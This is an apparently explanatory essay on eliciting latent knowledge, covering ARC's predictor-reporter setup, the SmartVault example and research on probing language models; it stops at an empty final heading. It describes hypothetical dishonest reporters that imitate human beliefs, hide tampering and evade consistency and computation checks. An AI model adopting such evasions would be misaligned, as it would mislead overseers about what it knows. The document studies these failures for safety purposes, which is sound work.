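# Whether a reporter that does its own inference still elicits a predictor's knowledge

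## Predictors, reporters and who does the inference

Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is a problem in AI safety research. A trained model may work out facts about the world without stating them in its output, and the problem is to extract those facts as true answers to plain questions, including questions whose answers no person can check. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), written for Christiano's Alignment Research Center (ARC), named the problem. It relies on thought experiments and includes no trials on real models.

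Their main example is a model that predicts what a security camera will show if a machine carries out a given plan. Some plans keep the valuables in the room safe. Others let a thief put a fake picture of the room in front of the camera and steal them, and the footage looks just as good. To predict the footage correctly in those cases, the model must somehow take the tampering into account. The people choosing between plans see only the footage, and they would like to ask the model about what the footage doesn't show.

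Christiano and colleagues call such a model the predictor, and the word also fits any trained model whose knowledge somebody wants. (People who experiment on language models tend to say target model.) A neural network turns its input into its output through many layers of arithmetic, and the numbers it computes along the way are its activations. Whatever the predictor has worked out about the thief must be somewhere in those numbers, but they are unlabeled, so a person cannot simply look up the answer. A reporter is anything that people train or build to answer questions from the predictor's internal state. It can be as small as a probe, a simple classifier that predicts one property from activations, or as large as a full language model. In ARC's basic design, the reporter is an extra branch on the predictor. It shares all the computation used to figure out the scene, then produces an answer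 where the predictor would produce a video.

Asking the model directly, though simpler, may not be enough to elicit its knowledge. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a project page from the language-model research group EleutherAI, explains that people often write false things, so learning to continue text in the most likely way does not teach a model to continue it truthfully. Later training on human feedback can make the model even less truthful unless developers take steps to prevent this. A reporter that works from the model's activations does not rely on its output.

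Training a reporter requires questions with known answers. People can supply those for simple scenes, where they can follow everything that happens. Christiano and colleagues imagine a weak AI running the security system, whose attempts at tampering are so clumsy that any evaluator would notice. For complicated scenes nobody can supply reliable answers, and a reporter trained on unreliable ones would learn to copy the mistakes. So the reporter trains on questions people can check, and people then rely on it for the ones they can't, which are the reason they wanted a reporter. They hope that the predictor already understands the scene and that translating this understanding is the most natural way to answer. Good answers on the checkable questions do not prove that this happened, because two kinds of reporter would give them: a direct translator, which puts the predictor's own conclusions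 into human terms, and a human simulator, which works out what a person would believe after seeing the same footage.

A reporter that can reason may also combine a few of the predictor's intermediate results into a conclusion the predictor never reached, or answer from what it learned in its own training. Reporter-side inference is any computation by which the reporter reaches a conclusion that the predictor did not compute. Whether it is a problem depends on what eliciting the predictor's knowledge is meant to achieve, and ARC defines success fairly specifically.

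### ARC's standard for success

The statement starts from a model that somebody would have trained anyway to minimize a number called the loss (for a forecaster, a measure of how far the forecasts miss). A solution to ELK supplies a modified model that can also answer questions in ordinary language. The modified model must take a similar amount of computation to train, run in similar time, and do the original job about as well when nobody asks it anything. Most importantly, it must not give an answer that it unambiguously "knows" to be worse than some other answer.

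Christiano and colleagues have no formal definition of knowledge, and they leave the final verdict to human judgment. In its place they list informal signs. A bad answer is compelling evidence of failure when all of these hold:

- The question is plainly about some fact in the outside world, and the answer given is very different from the better one.
- The fact has observable effects that people roughly understand, and the model can handle the language people use to talk about it.
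- The fact matters to the loss, in the sense that other outputs would have scored better if the fact had been otherwise.
- Some feature of the model's computation robustly correlates with the fact, and that correlation causes the model to get a lower loss.
- On the particular input, and by way of the same feature, the model's output scores much better in the real world than it would in a world where the bad answer was right.

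The causal sign matters most. Activations correlate with many things that a network doesn't use, so correlation alone would greatly overstate what the predictor knows. Even the full list of signs is not a definition, because the three researchers allow that a case could show every sign and still leave people feeling that the model did not really know.

This standard rules out answers worse than the best one the system has, but it allows answers that go beyond what the predictor worked out, limited only by the running time. ARC could not easily have banned inference by the reporter, because the honest reporter in its own examples does a lot of computation. Suppose a predictor represents a room as a list of positions and what occupies each one, and a person wants to know whether a diamond is in the room, in a robber's bag or out of the country. The direct translator has to loop over the positions,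 find the diamond and check which of the person's categories its position falls under.

A more detailed example replaces the world with Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch between alive and dead by fixed rules. The predictor holds a probability for each possible history of the grid. People see only cell counts over large blocks, and they think in terms of objects, such as a five-cell pattern that travels diagonally. Suppose someone asks how likely one of these objects is to be at a certain spot at a certain time. The honest reporter converts the object into its cell pattern, goes through every history the predictor holds, and adds up the probabilities of those in which the pattern is there at that time. If there are three histories with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the pattern is there in the first and third, the reporter answers 0.7, which the predictor never computed.

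Finding the right activations can also take work. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, a review of 197 proposals from a prize contest held after the original report, considers a predictor that keeps a list of claims about the world in some internal language. A claim's position in the list may depend on the order in which the predictor came across the facts, so a reporter cannot know in advance where to look and has to choose each lookup as it goes.

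### A van and four questions

A small numerical example makes it easier to see where reading gradually becomes inferring. Suppose a predictor only forecasts how far along a road a van will be at 14:30, and its loss is the squared error in kilometres. Its activations hold the van's departure time, 14:00, and speed, 30 km/h, as well as its plate number, 3233, because the plate was part of the input. The predictor multiplies half an hour by 30 km/h and outputs 15 km. Someone then attaches a reporter and asks it four questions.

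| Question | Answer | Work left for the reporter | Does the predictor's loss depend on it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where is the van at 14:30? | At 15 km | None, beyond finding the number | Yes, this is the forecast itself |
| Has it passed the bridge at 10 km by then? | Yes | One comparison, 15 with 10 | Yes |
| Will it reach the border at 90 km before 16:45? | No, it arrives at 17:00 | 90 ÷ 30 = 3 hours, counted from 14:00 and compared with 16:45 | No |
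| What are the prime factors of its plate number? | 53 and 61 | A search; trying the primes in order, the sixteenth one works | No |

The predictor never compared anything with the bridge. A reporter that answered "no" to the bridge question would still clearly fail ARC's test, because the forecast scores well only if the van has passed the bridge. A van short of the bridge would be at least 5 km from where the predictor put it, giving a loss of 25 or more. This is true whether or not any activation represents bridges.

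Asking about the border seems to go only a little further, but it is a different case. The speed in the activations does correlate with a late arrival at the border, but it lowers the loss because it correlates with the position at 14:30. The van could break down or speed up at 15:00 without changing the loss. A reporter that answers "no, it arrives at 17:00" has added its own premise that the van keeps going at the same speed. It also needs the predictor's speed estimate to be more accurate than training required. If the true speed were 33 km/h, the 14:30 forecast would miss by only 1.5 km, but the van would be at the border by about 16:44 and the reporter would be wrong.

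The digits 3233 on the plate determine the factors, so in one sense the activations contained that information. Finding the factors still takes a search, which is why some researchers count only usable information, the part that a reader with limited computation can extract. The predictor ran no such search, so it would be odd to say it knew the factors.

Three steps of arithmetic are enough for a reporter to reach a new conclusion about the border, while the Game of Life reporter may go through millions of histories and only translate. A better way to separate these cases than counting operations is to ask whether the predictor did well at its own task because the answer was what it was. This requires a person to judge counterfactuals about the predictor's loss, which is manageable for a van and much harder for a large network.

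ARC's standard permits the reporter either to answer the border and plate questions or to decline them. The standard is harder to apply if the reporter finds that 3233 is 53 times 61 and then answers that 3233 is prime. It covers the whole modified model, including the reporter, so something in the system had the better answer. But the listed signs tie knowledge to the original loss, which factoring does not lower, so the false answer would pass under a literal reading. A human judge would probably fail it. Either way, the more a reporter can work out for itself, the more it holds that people would need some other way to check.

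### How a reporter's own inference can mislead

A reporter that does its own inference can lead people to credit the predictor with knowledge it does not have. A safety reviewer who reads "the van will miss 16:45" may be correctly informed about the van but misinformed about the predictor, and may start to ask why a model with a half-hour horizon is tracking border crossings. A reporter can also cause this error without doing any arithmetic, through its choice of interpretation. Christiano and colleagues warn that when a human concept is a very complicated function of the predictor's internals, more complex even than the predictor, a reporter can easily make up the structure its evaluators are looking for. *For ELK truth is mostly a distraction*, a response to ARC's report, similarly argues that, by default, reporters will find interpretations of the predictor's network under which the teacher's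 answers are "true". ARC's standard does not prevent this, because it compares answers with better answers, and an accurate answer passes whether the predictor or the reporter worked it out.

A reporter may also replace the predictor's view with its own. Suppose the reporter is a language model that has picked up the idea that vans on main roads travel at about 60 km/h. Asked for the van's position at 14:30, it answers 30 km and never uses the 15 km encoded in the predictor's activations. If the predictor was right, this clearly violates ARC's standard. If the predictor was wrong and the van really is at 30 km, the case is harder to judge because it depends on what people wanted from the reporter. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley and colleagues, 2023) describes the aim of ELK as finding patterns in activations that robustly track the true state of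 the world, even where the model's output is untrusted and hard to verify. A reporter that gets the truth from elsewhere would give the same answers as such a pattern without having found one. That is an improvement for someone who only needs to locate the van, but it hides the predictor's error from someone who needs to know what the predictor is about to act on, for example because a scheduling system will send a second vehicle to meet the van at 15 km.

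The last danger is that the reporter leaves out something the predictor knows, so that valid steps can lead to a false answer. In a variant of the example, the predictor forecasts the dot on a tracking map, and somebody has moved the tracker from the van to a car. The car leaves at 14:00 at 30 km/h, while the van stays at the depot. To put the dot at 15 km instead of 0, the predictor has to represent the switch. A reporter that compares the 15 km with the bridge at 10 km and answers that the van has crossed has done the arithmetic correctly but ignored the switch. This fails ARC's standard because the system had the better answer. The omission would not count as a failure if nobody asked where the van was, because the standard covers only answers to questions. ARC also limits it to what it calls narrow elicitation, meaning questions that already make sense to the person asking and would have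 a clear answer for anyone who understood what was going on. For events that people have no concepts for, Christiano and colleagues would accept a reporter that attributed them to chance.

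## Penalising computation in ARC's SmartVault

Christiano and colleagues imagine a security system that guards a diamond in a building they call the SmartVault. The predictor forecasts footage for each plan, and another model, which has learned to copy people's ratings of footage, scores it. The system carries out the plan with the best score, even if that plan swaps the diamond for a convincing fake.

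The three researchers treat the search for a solution as a game. A builder proposes a way of training the reporter, and a breaker describes a possible world in which that training would produce a dishonest reporter. The world can be unlikely, because they want a method that works however the predictor thinks. A counterexample therefore shows that a penalty can fail, but gives little idea of how often it would.

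### Two reporters with the same training loss

In the world the breaker uses most, the predictor reasons with a Bayes net, a set of variables with arrows marking which variables' probabilities depend on which others. One variable may be whether the diamond is in the room, and another may be the voltage on some wire. The predictor fixes the variables it can observe, works out the probabilities of the rest, and uses them to predict the footage. If it predicts a diamond on camera because a robber will tamper with the camera, those probabilities have to reflect the tampering. People reason with their own Bayes net, which has different variables. Real networks are surely messier, and Christiano and colleagues agree, but they find it hard to see why a method that works on a messy network would fail on a tidy one.

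The direct translator uses a separate function to compute each variable in the human net from the predictor's variables, like the loop that turns a list of positions into "in the room" or "in a robber's bag". The human simulator takes only the footage and the plan from the predictor. The reporter then does the rest of the inference in the human net, without using anything the predictor worked out about the robber.

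When all the training labels are correct, both reporters answer every training question correctly, so they have the same loss. It is then hard to say which one would be found by gradient descent, the usual training procedure, which adjusts a network's numbers in small steps to lower the loss. If a person mislabels a video, the simulator copies the mistake and gets a lower loss than the translator.

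Better labels force a reporter that imitates a human observer to do more computation, but they don't rule it out. Suppose one person operates the vault, tries to fool the others, and then labels the video. The camera software has a hundred flaws. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and exploits number 9, while an observer thinks of 12, 17 and 90, checks those and concludes that all is well. A reporter that imitates this observer gets the question wrong. A reporter that imitates a more patient observer gets it right by checking all hundred flaws instead of three, but it still uses only the footage and the plan from the predictor. Christiano and colleagues also consider labels from people with AI assistants, and again they find a stronger imitator that passes by doing more work.

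So they turn from what a reporter answers to how it computes. Their pseudocode adds a term to the loss:

loss = answer loss + 0.1 × penalty

The 0.1 is a placeholder for the penalty's weight. If two reporters have the same answer loss, training should favour the one with the smaller penalty, whatever the weight. The weight starts to matter when some labels are wrong. Say the penalty is time in seconds, the translator takes 0.03 and the simulator 0.05, and each answer that disagrees with its label has a loss of 1. The translator's weighted penalty is lower by 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002, and two bad labels in a thousand are enough to cancel that advantage.

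### Complexity

ARC's pseudocode for a complexity penalty sums the squares of the reporter's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, though ARC doubts that this is the most realistic measure. A human simulator has to contain a whole model of how people think the world works, including how each concept bears on the others, while a translator needs only a definition of each concept in the predictor's terms. This difference in complexity should grow if somebody trains a separate reporter for one narrow question, such as where the diamonds are, because the simulator still needs its entire human model but the translator needs only a few definitions.

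The breaker responds by enlarging the predictor. The simulator's size depends only on the human net, but the translator's definitions get longer the further the predictor's concepts are from human ones. "How many people are in the room?" might be a short function of the variables in a predictor that tracks rigid bodies. The function would be longer for a predictor that tracks molecules, longer still for one that tracks atoms, and could be larger than the human model for one that works with physical fields. Likewise, in the Game of Life example, the translator has to store the exact cell pattern of every object, so an object of a million cells takes about a million entries, while a person's rule for the same object may be as short as "moves diagonally at speed 1".

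Christiano and colleagues see no obvious upper limit on the translator's complexity, and *getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022*, a review of proposals to train for fast computation, also treats it as potentially unbounded. That would be a problem, because any training process only searches up to some size. But a translator can grow without limit and still stay small relative to its predictor. If it always had 0.1% of the predictor's complexity, learning the two together would be little harder than learning the predictor alone.

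The argument for this kind of relative limit depends on tying knowledge to the original loss, as ARC's signs of knowledge do. Whatever the predictor uses to lower its loss is already somewhere in its computation, so at worst a reporter would contain a copy of that computation plus a fixed amount of material about human concepts. The argument against the limit is that answering people's questions can take further computation. A predictor may hold the diamond's position and the vault's boundaries without ever comparing them, and a reporter has to compare them to answer whether the diamond is inside. One comparison takes little computation, but the possible questions are endless, and some need very long calculations. So the limit seems right for a reporter that only passes on what the predictor used, but wrong for one that must also answer whatever follows from it. The problem is much smaller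 if people can fix a list of questions in advance, because they can then bound the computation for each one by breaking it into simpler questions.

### Computation time

The time penalty is how long the reporter takes to answer, measured by reading a clock before and after. Christiano and colleagues note that in practice one would calculate the time from the network's architecture, so that the penalty is differentiable and can be used in gradient descent. A simulator has to do inference in the human net to answer even one question, whereas a translator only has to look up what the predictor has already inferred. But looking things up also takes time. With 10¹³ variables in the predictor, almost any question might require the translator to visit a great many of them.

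Suppose the predictor has N variables and the translator needs 0.01N steps to answer a question. The simulator could need either 10⁹ steps, whatever the predictor's size, or 0.1N steps.

| Predictor's variables (N) | Translator (0.01N) | Simulator with fixed cost | Simulator with cost 0.1N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁰ | 10⁸ | 10⁹ | 10⁹ |
| 10¹¹ | 10⁹ | 10⁹ | 10¹⁰ |
| 10¹³ | 10¹¹ | 10⁹ | 10¹² |

The translator needs less computation than a simulator with a fixed amount of computation when the predictor is small, the same amount at 10¹¹ variables, and a hundred times as much at 10¹³. If the simulator's computation grows with the predictor, the translator needs a tenth as much at every size. The simulator's computation might well grow, because a simulator that still fits the labels as they improve is one that reasons as well as it can, while the translator can reuse reasoning that the predictor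 had to do anyway.

Whether the simulator needs that much computation depends on the training questions. Exact inference can't always be done with little computation, because many processes are easy to carry out and very hard to reverse. Suppose a robber encrypts a message with a 40-bit key and the camera records only the encrypted text. Encrypting the message takes one pass, but recovering it without the key can take up to 2⁴⁰ tries, about a trillion. A predictor that simulated the robber forwards would already have the message, and a translator could look it up, while a simulator working from the footage would have to break the cipher. But the reporter trains on real recordings, where the predictor also has to infer from the footage what happened. Christiano and colleagues point out that a puzzle based on encryption could be too hard for both reporters, in which case it gives the translator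 no advantage.

The builder would need training questions that are hard to answer from the footage but easy to answer from the predictor's state, and people would still have to be sure of the answers. ARC didn't know how to produce such questions and left the search for them open, but it considered this counterexample much more hopeful than the earlier ones.

Even hard questions might not be enough, because translation also has to beat every other way of saving time. A simulator could store shortcuts for the most common situations. Under an extreme time penalty, the fastest reporter would be a table of memorized answers, which is useless for new questions, so a time penalty also needs some limit on complexity. According to *getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022*, training with both would select for low loss per unit of computation, relative to the length of the reporter's description,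 and the human simulator could win unless someone balanced speed against complexity very carefully.

ARC's limit on the running time of the whole system is also a crude computation penalty, since it stops a reporter from doing far more computation than the predictor. But it does very little against a simulator that needs a fixed amount of computation, and it does less as predictors grow. If "about the same time" allowed 1% extra, a reporter for a predictor with 10¹³ variables could take 10¹¹ steps (counting one step per variable), a hundred times as many as that simulator needs.

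### Reading late activations

A more targeted penalty depends on which activations the reporter uses. The predictor computes its variables in some order, ending with the forecast footage. A simulator needs the finished footage, but a translator needs only the variables about the diamond itself. So Christiano and colleagues suggest letting the reporter choose which activations it reads and penalising it for all the computation the predictor needed to produce them. This is a bit like attaching a reporter to every layer of a network and preferring the one that branches off earliest.

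Suppose the predictor takes 100 steps to process a video. In the story, a robber puts a fake screen in front of the camera and leaves with the diamond, and the screen rips long afterwards, revealing the theft to a person watching. The predictor infers the theft at step 40. The translator can stop there and use 5 steps of its own to put the answer into human terms, for a total of 45. The simulator's answer depends on whether the footage ever reveals the theft, which it can't determine until about step 100, so it needs about 105 steps.

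This works only if the penalty counts the reporter's own 5 steps. Otherwise, the reporter with the lowest penalty would read only the earliest activations, the predictor's inputs and random choices, and re-derive everything else. Its penalty would be zero whether it then translated or simulated. The penalty would therefore push the reporter to build its own copy of the predictor instead of reading the predictor's computation.

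In the pseudocode, the predictor picks its internal state partly at random. For instance, a variable with a mean of 15 and a spread of 2 gets the value 15 + 2 × 0.5 = 16 if the random draw is 0.5. The reporter receives the random draws, the footage so far and the plan, but not the finished state. It has to compute anything else it uses, and is penalised for the time this takes. Computing a late variable means first computing everything it depends on, so late variables automatically incur a larger penalty.

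This makes it hard to draw a line between reading and inferring. The honest reporter now recomputes the first 40 steps of the predictor's work before it translates. It derives the theft itself, and it counts as a translator because its derivation follows the predictor's. If it ran separately, the predictor and reporter together would take 100 + 45 = 145 steps, compared with 105 for a reporter that could read the result of step 40 from the predictor's memory. Christiano and colleagues don't specify how many extra steps would still count as similar time.

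In the counterexample, a more careful robber tampers with the camera at step 20 so that it will keep showing the diamond whatever happens. He will steal the diamond only if he can do so without leaving any clue. It is clear at step 20 that no person watching will ever believe the diamond is gone, but whether he steals it becomes clear only at step 40. A reporter that stops as soon as it can show either that the diamond will stay or that people will believe it stayed can answer "still there" after 20 + 5 = 25 steps, whereas the translator needs 45.

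This shortcut does no harm in training, where people are right whenever they are confident, so the two conditions always agree. Because the penalty applies to average computation, the shortcut can reduce it even if it rarely helps. If it saved 20 steps on one training question in twenty, it would save one step per question on average, which would reduce the penalty as long as checking whether it applies took less than one step per question. The resulting reporter may translate honestly most of the time but give a false answer about the robber that people most need to hear about.

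### Checking answers against each other

Christiano and colleagues thought that computation penalties would become more plausible if the reporter's answers also had to fit together across many videos. A simulator gives the most convincing account of each video separately, and those accounts can be strange when taken together.

Suppose a robber will take the diamond unless the vault stops him, and some plans include a harmless-looking step, repeatedly accessing one spot in the computer's memory, that can corrupt the camera. The predictor has learned this, so for those plans it gives a 49% chance of tampering and a 1% chance that the vault really stops the robber, and the diamond looks safe in about 50% of cases. A person who doesn't see the connection would give each explanation 1% and expect the diamond to look safe only 2% of the time. The simulator takes the predictor's footage and explains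 it as that person would, splitting the cases where the diamond looks safe evenly between the two explanations. It reports tampering in 25% of cases and a successful defence in another 25%, and almost never both at once, though two unrelated events with those chances should coincide in about 6% of cases. A checker who compares answers over many videos could notice this missing overlap and penalise it.

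To get around the check, a bad reporter has to adjust its answers, so it needs to know which way people's expectations are wrong. Finding this out seems to require running the huge predictor many times, which would take a great deal of computation. The breaker replies that the reporter could instead use a model of intermediate size that is good enough to catch the person's mistakes. Suppose the intermediate model is twice as large as the human net, and the predictor is 10¹² times as large as the human net. A thousand runs of the intermediate model then take as much computation as 2,000 runs of the human net, while a translator that has to touch 1% of the predictor takes as much as 10¹⁰ runs. The cheat therefore uses about five million times less computation. This doesn't show that a suitable intermediate model exists for a given predictor, and ARC called its own argument far from watertight.

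### What the prize entries added

In January and February 2022, the Alignment Research Center held a prize contest that let other people take the builder's role. It paid out $274,000: 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 for proposals that got past every counterexample it had already published, and 24 honorable mentions of $1,000 each. It still found a counterexample to each main family of proposals. Several of these bear directly on whether computation, or dependence on the predictor, can reveal that a reporter is reading.

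Some entrants proposed rewarding reporters whose answers change when the predictor's internal state changes. Take two plans that produce identical footage, one in which the diamond stays and one in which a robber takes it. The simulator gives the same answer for both because it sees only the footage, while the translator gives different answers. The counterexample is a reporter that uses the predictor's state as a random seed. Suppose a person who had watched the footage would put the chance of a hidden theft at 2%. The reporter arbitrarily turns the predictor's activations into a number from 0 to 99 and answers "stolen" if the number is 0 or 1. Its answers depend on the activations and agree with the footage, but they have nothing to do with what the robber did, so sensitivity to the activations doesn't prove that a reporter is reporting what the predictor knows. Where a simulator needs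 much less computation than a translator, so does a simulator with a random seed.

Other entrants wanted to penalize a reporter for looking at too many activations. The Alignment Research Center found that a reporter that could choose which activations to look at was open to nearly the same trick as the one with the careful robber, because a few activations are sometimes enough to determine what people will believe but not what is true.

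Compressing the predictor's state into a short summary that can answer questions but can't be used to reconstruct the footage seemed more promising. But producing the best possible summary would mean simulating a person, keeping only the distinctions that person would draw, and discarding whatever else the predictor knew. It isn't clear that this is computationally feasible. The reviewers expected the best practical summary to involve translating the predictor's knowledge in some places and imitating people in others. They reached a similar conclusion about training reporters for a series of gradually stronger predictors, so that each reporter has to change only a little. If a new predictor adds a second, very different way of modelling the world, the update that takes the least computation may be to keep translating the old part and simulate a person for the new one.

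One family of proposals tried to use computation as an incentive for honesty. The predictor would hand some of its work to a second AI that reasons in human terms, and it would need to describe the situation truthfully to get useful help. The reviewers pointed out that a false description might get more work done. For example, the reporter could describe a room with a computer whose output is very important, and the second AI would then spend its time running whatever program the predictor wanted.

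### Reading, deriving and substituting

Each of these penalties favours reporters that compute less, but it is less clear that they favour reporters that use the predictor's conclusions. In the earlier van example, a reporter can answer whether the van has passed the bridge by reading the forecast of 15 km and making one comparison, or by working out the position again from the raw input. Reading the forecast takes less computation, so a time penalty helps. For the border question, the reporter has to derive something new in any case, but taking the departure time and speed from the activations saves work, so the penalty still tends to keep its premises tied to the predictor's. For the prime factors of the plate number, the penalty makes no difference, because the reporter runs the same search whether it takes the number from the activations or from the input.

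The penalty can therefore distinguish honest derivation from substitution only where the predictor has already done work that would take a lot of computation to redo. It also disfavours honest derivation wherever a guess would pass. For example, assuming that vans on main roads travel at 60 km/h takes one multiplication and no reading. Training questions about slow vans would expose this guess, but without them the penalty favours it.

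*Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve*, a commentary on ARC's setup, also treats the human simulator as one example of a reporter that learns to reason on its own instead of looking at the predictor. It argues that skills learned on human-level questions won't carry over to harder ones. On this view, the aim is to give the reporter a particular structure, and the problem has little to do with wanting to please people. The argument may be only partly right, because a reporter with its own good model of vaults and robbers might well generalise to some harder questions.

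Christiano and colleagues proposed targeting substitution directly by penalizing reporters that work with many predictors. A simulator needs only the footage and the plan, so it would work with almost any predictor, whereas a translator would give gibberish if attached to a different one. A bad reporter can easily get around this penalty. It stores a description of the predictor it expects, checks a random part of the predictor against that description before each question, and answers nonsense if the check fails. The description takes little memory if the predictor is simple to describe, as a vast grid with a few physical laws would be. The reporter then fails with other predictors, as the penalty requires, but uses its own only for the check.

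ARC had a weaker fallback goal. The reporter that uses the least computation doesn't have to translate every time, as long as it has learned how to and sometimes does. The reporter that stops at step 25 may be an example, since it presumably needs to translate when no early answer is available. If people could identify and remove its shortcuts, they would be left with a translator. ARC put the chance of improving the penalties enough to reach this goal at under 50%.

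For anyone who had to act without a solution, ARC recommended training many reporters with different combinations of penalties and rejecting any plan for which even one reported tampering. Reporters that go wrong will usually answer as a person would, so a warning that no person would have given is worth taking seriously even if only a minority of reporters give it. This works only if nobody trains the reporters to raise alarms or to disagree for the sake of variety.

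## Part-of-speech probes and their control tasks

ARC's reporters were hypothetical, but researchers studying language had already faced the same question with real, much smaller ones. To find out what a trained network had learned about grammar, they froze it and trained a probe to predict some property of each word from the network's activations for that word. In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) traces the method to 2015, when two groups tried it on word vectors. Early probes were mostly linear, using only a weighted sum of the activations. Other researchers added hidden layers, which are intermediate units between the activations and the answer, because a network might store a useful property in a form that no weighted sum can recover.

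Researchers often probed for part of speech. "Love" is a noun in "love is blind" and a verb in "they love music", so a probe that sees only the activations for "love" can get both right only if the network has mixed in information about the surrounding words. Probes often reached about 97% accuracy. But Zhang and Bowman found in 2018 that accuracy was almost the same when the part of the network that mixes in context was untrained. If activations preserve the input, a large enough probe with enough examples can learn any task from them, so a high score may reflect what the probe learned rather than what the network learned.

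### A random tag for every word

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe could achieve alone. Their control task randomly assigns each word type (distinct word) one of the 45 real tags, in roughly the proportions in which those tags occur. If "dog" draws the past-tense verb tag, every "dog" in the corpus gets that tag. No network could have learned these pairings from ordinary text, so the probe has to recognize each word and memorize its tag. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

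They tested this on ELMo, a 2018 language model that computes a vector for each word in context, and trained the probes on about 40,000 hand-tagged sentences.

| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Two hidden layers, 1,000 units each | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| Linear, squeezed through 10 numbers | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
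| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

Adding a hidden layer of 1,000 units to the linear probe raised accuracy by 0.1 points on the real tags and 21.6 points on the random ones. Cutting that layer to 10 units lowered accuracy on the real tags by only 0.1 points, so the usual probes were far bigger than the task required. Training on fewer sentences also raised selectivity. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and was the most popular way to restrain probes, did not reliably raise selectivity. In the two-layer probe, it lowered selectivity from 4.2 to 3.4.

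On a harder task, finding which other word in the sentence each word depends on, a bilinear probe (roughly the linear probe's counterpart for pairs of words) got 89.0% right with a selectivity of 6.6, and a probe with one hidden layer got 92.3% right with a selectivity of −0.7. Hewitt and Liang took the extra accuracy as a sign that ELMo holds some information about sentence structure in a form the simpler probe can't extract, and they accepted that a researcher might reasonably choose the larger probe.

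Hewitt and Liang also examined the probes' mistakes. In names such as "Environmental Systems Co.", the probe with a hidden layer often tagged "Systems" as a plural name, whereas the human annotators had tagged it as a singular one. The linear probe made this mistake much less often. Hewitt and Liang suspected that the larger probe had combined two separate cues, that the word is part of a name and that it looks plural. If so, this is a very simple case of a reporter doing its own inference, and the inference gave a wrong answer. They did not test this hypothesis.

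### The case for the strongest probe

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, rejected the question of whether a probe reads the property or learns the task. They define probing as estimating mutual information, Shannon's measure of how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If T is the tag and R the activations, then

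I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

where H(T) is the uncertainty about the tag in bits, and H(T | R) is what remains for an ideal observer who has seen R. A real probe always leaves at least as much uncertainty as the ideal observer, so its result is a lower bound on the information. The more accurate the probe's predictions, the closer the bound is to the truth. On this view researchers should use the best probe they can build, whatever its size.

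By the data processing inequality, a standard theorem, computing something from data can't add information about anything else. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, computes its activations from the sentence S, so I(T; R) can't be greater than I(T; S). Pimentel and colleagues also assume that no two sentences produce identical activations, which is very plausible because activations are long lists of real numbers. Someone with unlimited computation could then recover the sentence from its activations, so I(T; R) can't be smaller than I(T; S) either. Under this definition, the activations therefore hold exactly as much information about grammar as the plain sentence does. We could learn about English from a perfect probe, but not about BERT. The same argument applies to an untrained network, provided it too gives every sentence its own activations.

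In practice their probes were far from perfect. They compared BERT with fastText, a set of fixed word vectors that ignore context. For English, the uncertainty about a word's tag was 3.61 bits, of which the probe on BERT left 0.23 and the probe on fastText left 0.39. But in Turkish BERT left 0.36 bits and fastText only 0.23. An ideal probe could not do worse on BERT, because BERT's activations also determine which word it is. With about 38,000 training words, the probe could not learn to use all the information in BERT's activations. BERT did better than fastText on part of speech in only five of eleven languages. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that researchers should turn to "ease of extraction" and define it properly, but did not attempt a definition themselves.

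They also objected to control tasks. The best solution to a control task is a table that lists each word's tag and guesses the most common one for unknown words, so choosing probes by selectivity means choosing ones that are bad at memorizing, which is a large part of knowing a language. In their view, the "Systems" errors were a reason to use better probes, because the larger probe was more accurate overall. That seems right if the aim is to match human tags. But a probe that corrected the network's mistakes would score higher on those tags while describing the network less accurately, which is the substitution problem from the van example.

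The two camps may differ less in practice than their arguments suggest. Pimentel and colleagues proposed their own comparison, which removes the context from the activations and subtracts the information that remains. Belinkov reports that Zhu and Rudzicz (2020) found the two criteria almost equivalent, in theory and in experiments. He also points out that giving each word a random tag suits properties of words, but that it is less clear how to build a control task for a property of a whole sentence. Most questions people would ask a predictor concern properties of whole sentences.

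### Measuring the effort

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how easily tags can be predicted from activations by the length of a message. Suppose Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the tags, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If the activations make the tags predictable, she can send a probe and then the few bits needed to correct its predictions. The total counts both the size of the probe and its errors. In a second version, she sends the first 0.1% of the tags without using a probe, they both train the same probe on those, she uses it to shorten the next batch, and so on. She never sends the probe itself, and the message is shorter if the probe learns from few examples.

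On ELMo's first contextual layer, the first method needed 85,000 bits to encode the real tags and 470,000 for the random ones. The second needed 96,000 and 515,000. The difference is clearest in ELMo's bottom layer, which doesn't use context. A large probe on that layer was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, 96.3% against 93.7%, but the random tags took 267,000 bits and the real ones 163,000. Accuracy was higher on the random tags in eight of the ten probe settings for that layer, but the random tags never took fewer bits. The first method also removes units that take more bits to encode than they save. Starting from two hidden layers of 1,000 units each, it kept 55 and 35 units for the real tags on the first contextual layer, and 272 and 260 for the random tags.

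The length depends on a prior, an agreement made in advance about which probes take few bits to send. *Pareto Probing* (Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues, 2020) objects that one can always choose a prior that favours a particular probe, and suggests plotting accuracy against complexity for many probes and comparing the whole curves. Judging by simplicity alone gives an absurd result. The best activations for a very simple probe are a code that only numbers the words, since a lookup table gets 86% of English tags right. ARC's extreme time penalty would similarly favour a table of memorized answers.

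Part of speech was also a poor test. In Basque, Finnish and Turkish, fixed word vectors gave higher accuracy than BERT at every level of probe complexity. When Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues had probes predict the complete grammatical structure of each sentence, the area under the English curve of accuracy against complexity was 0.57 for BERT and 0.40 for fastText. BERT was also ahead in Basque, Finnish and Turkish, but not in Marathi.

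### Usable information

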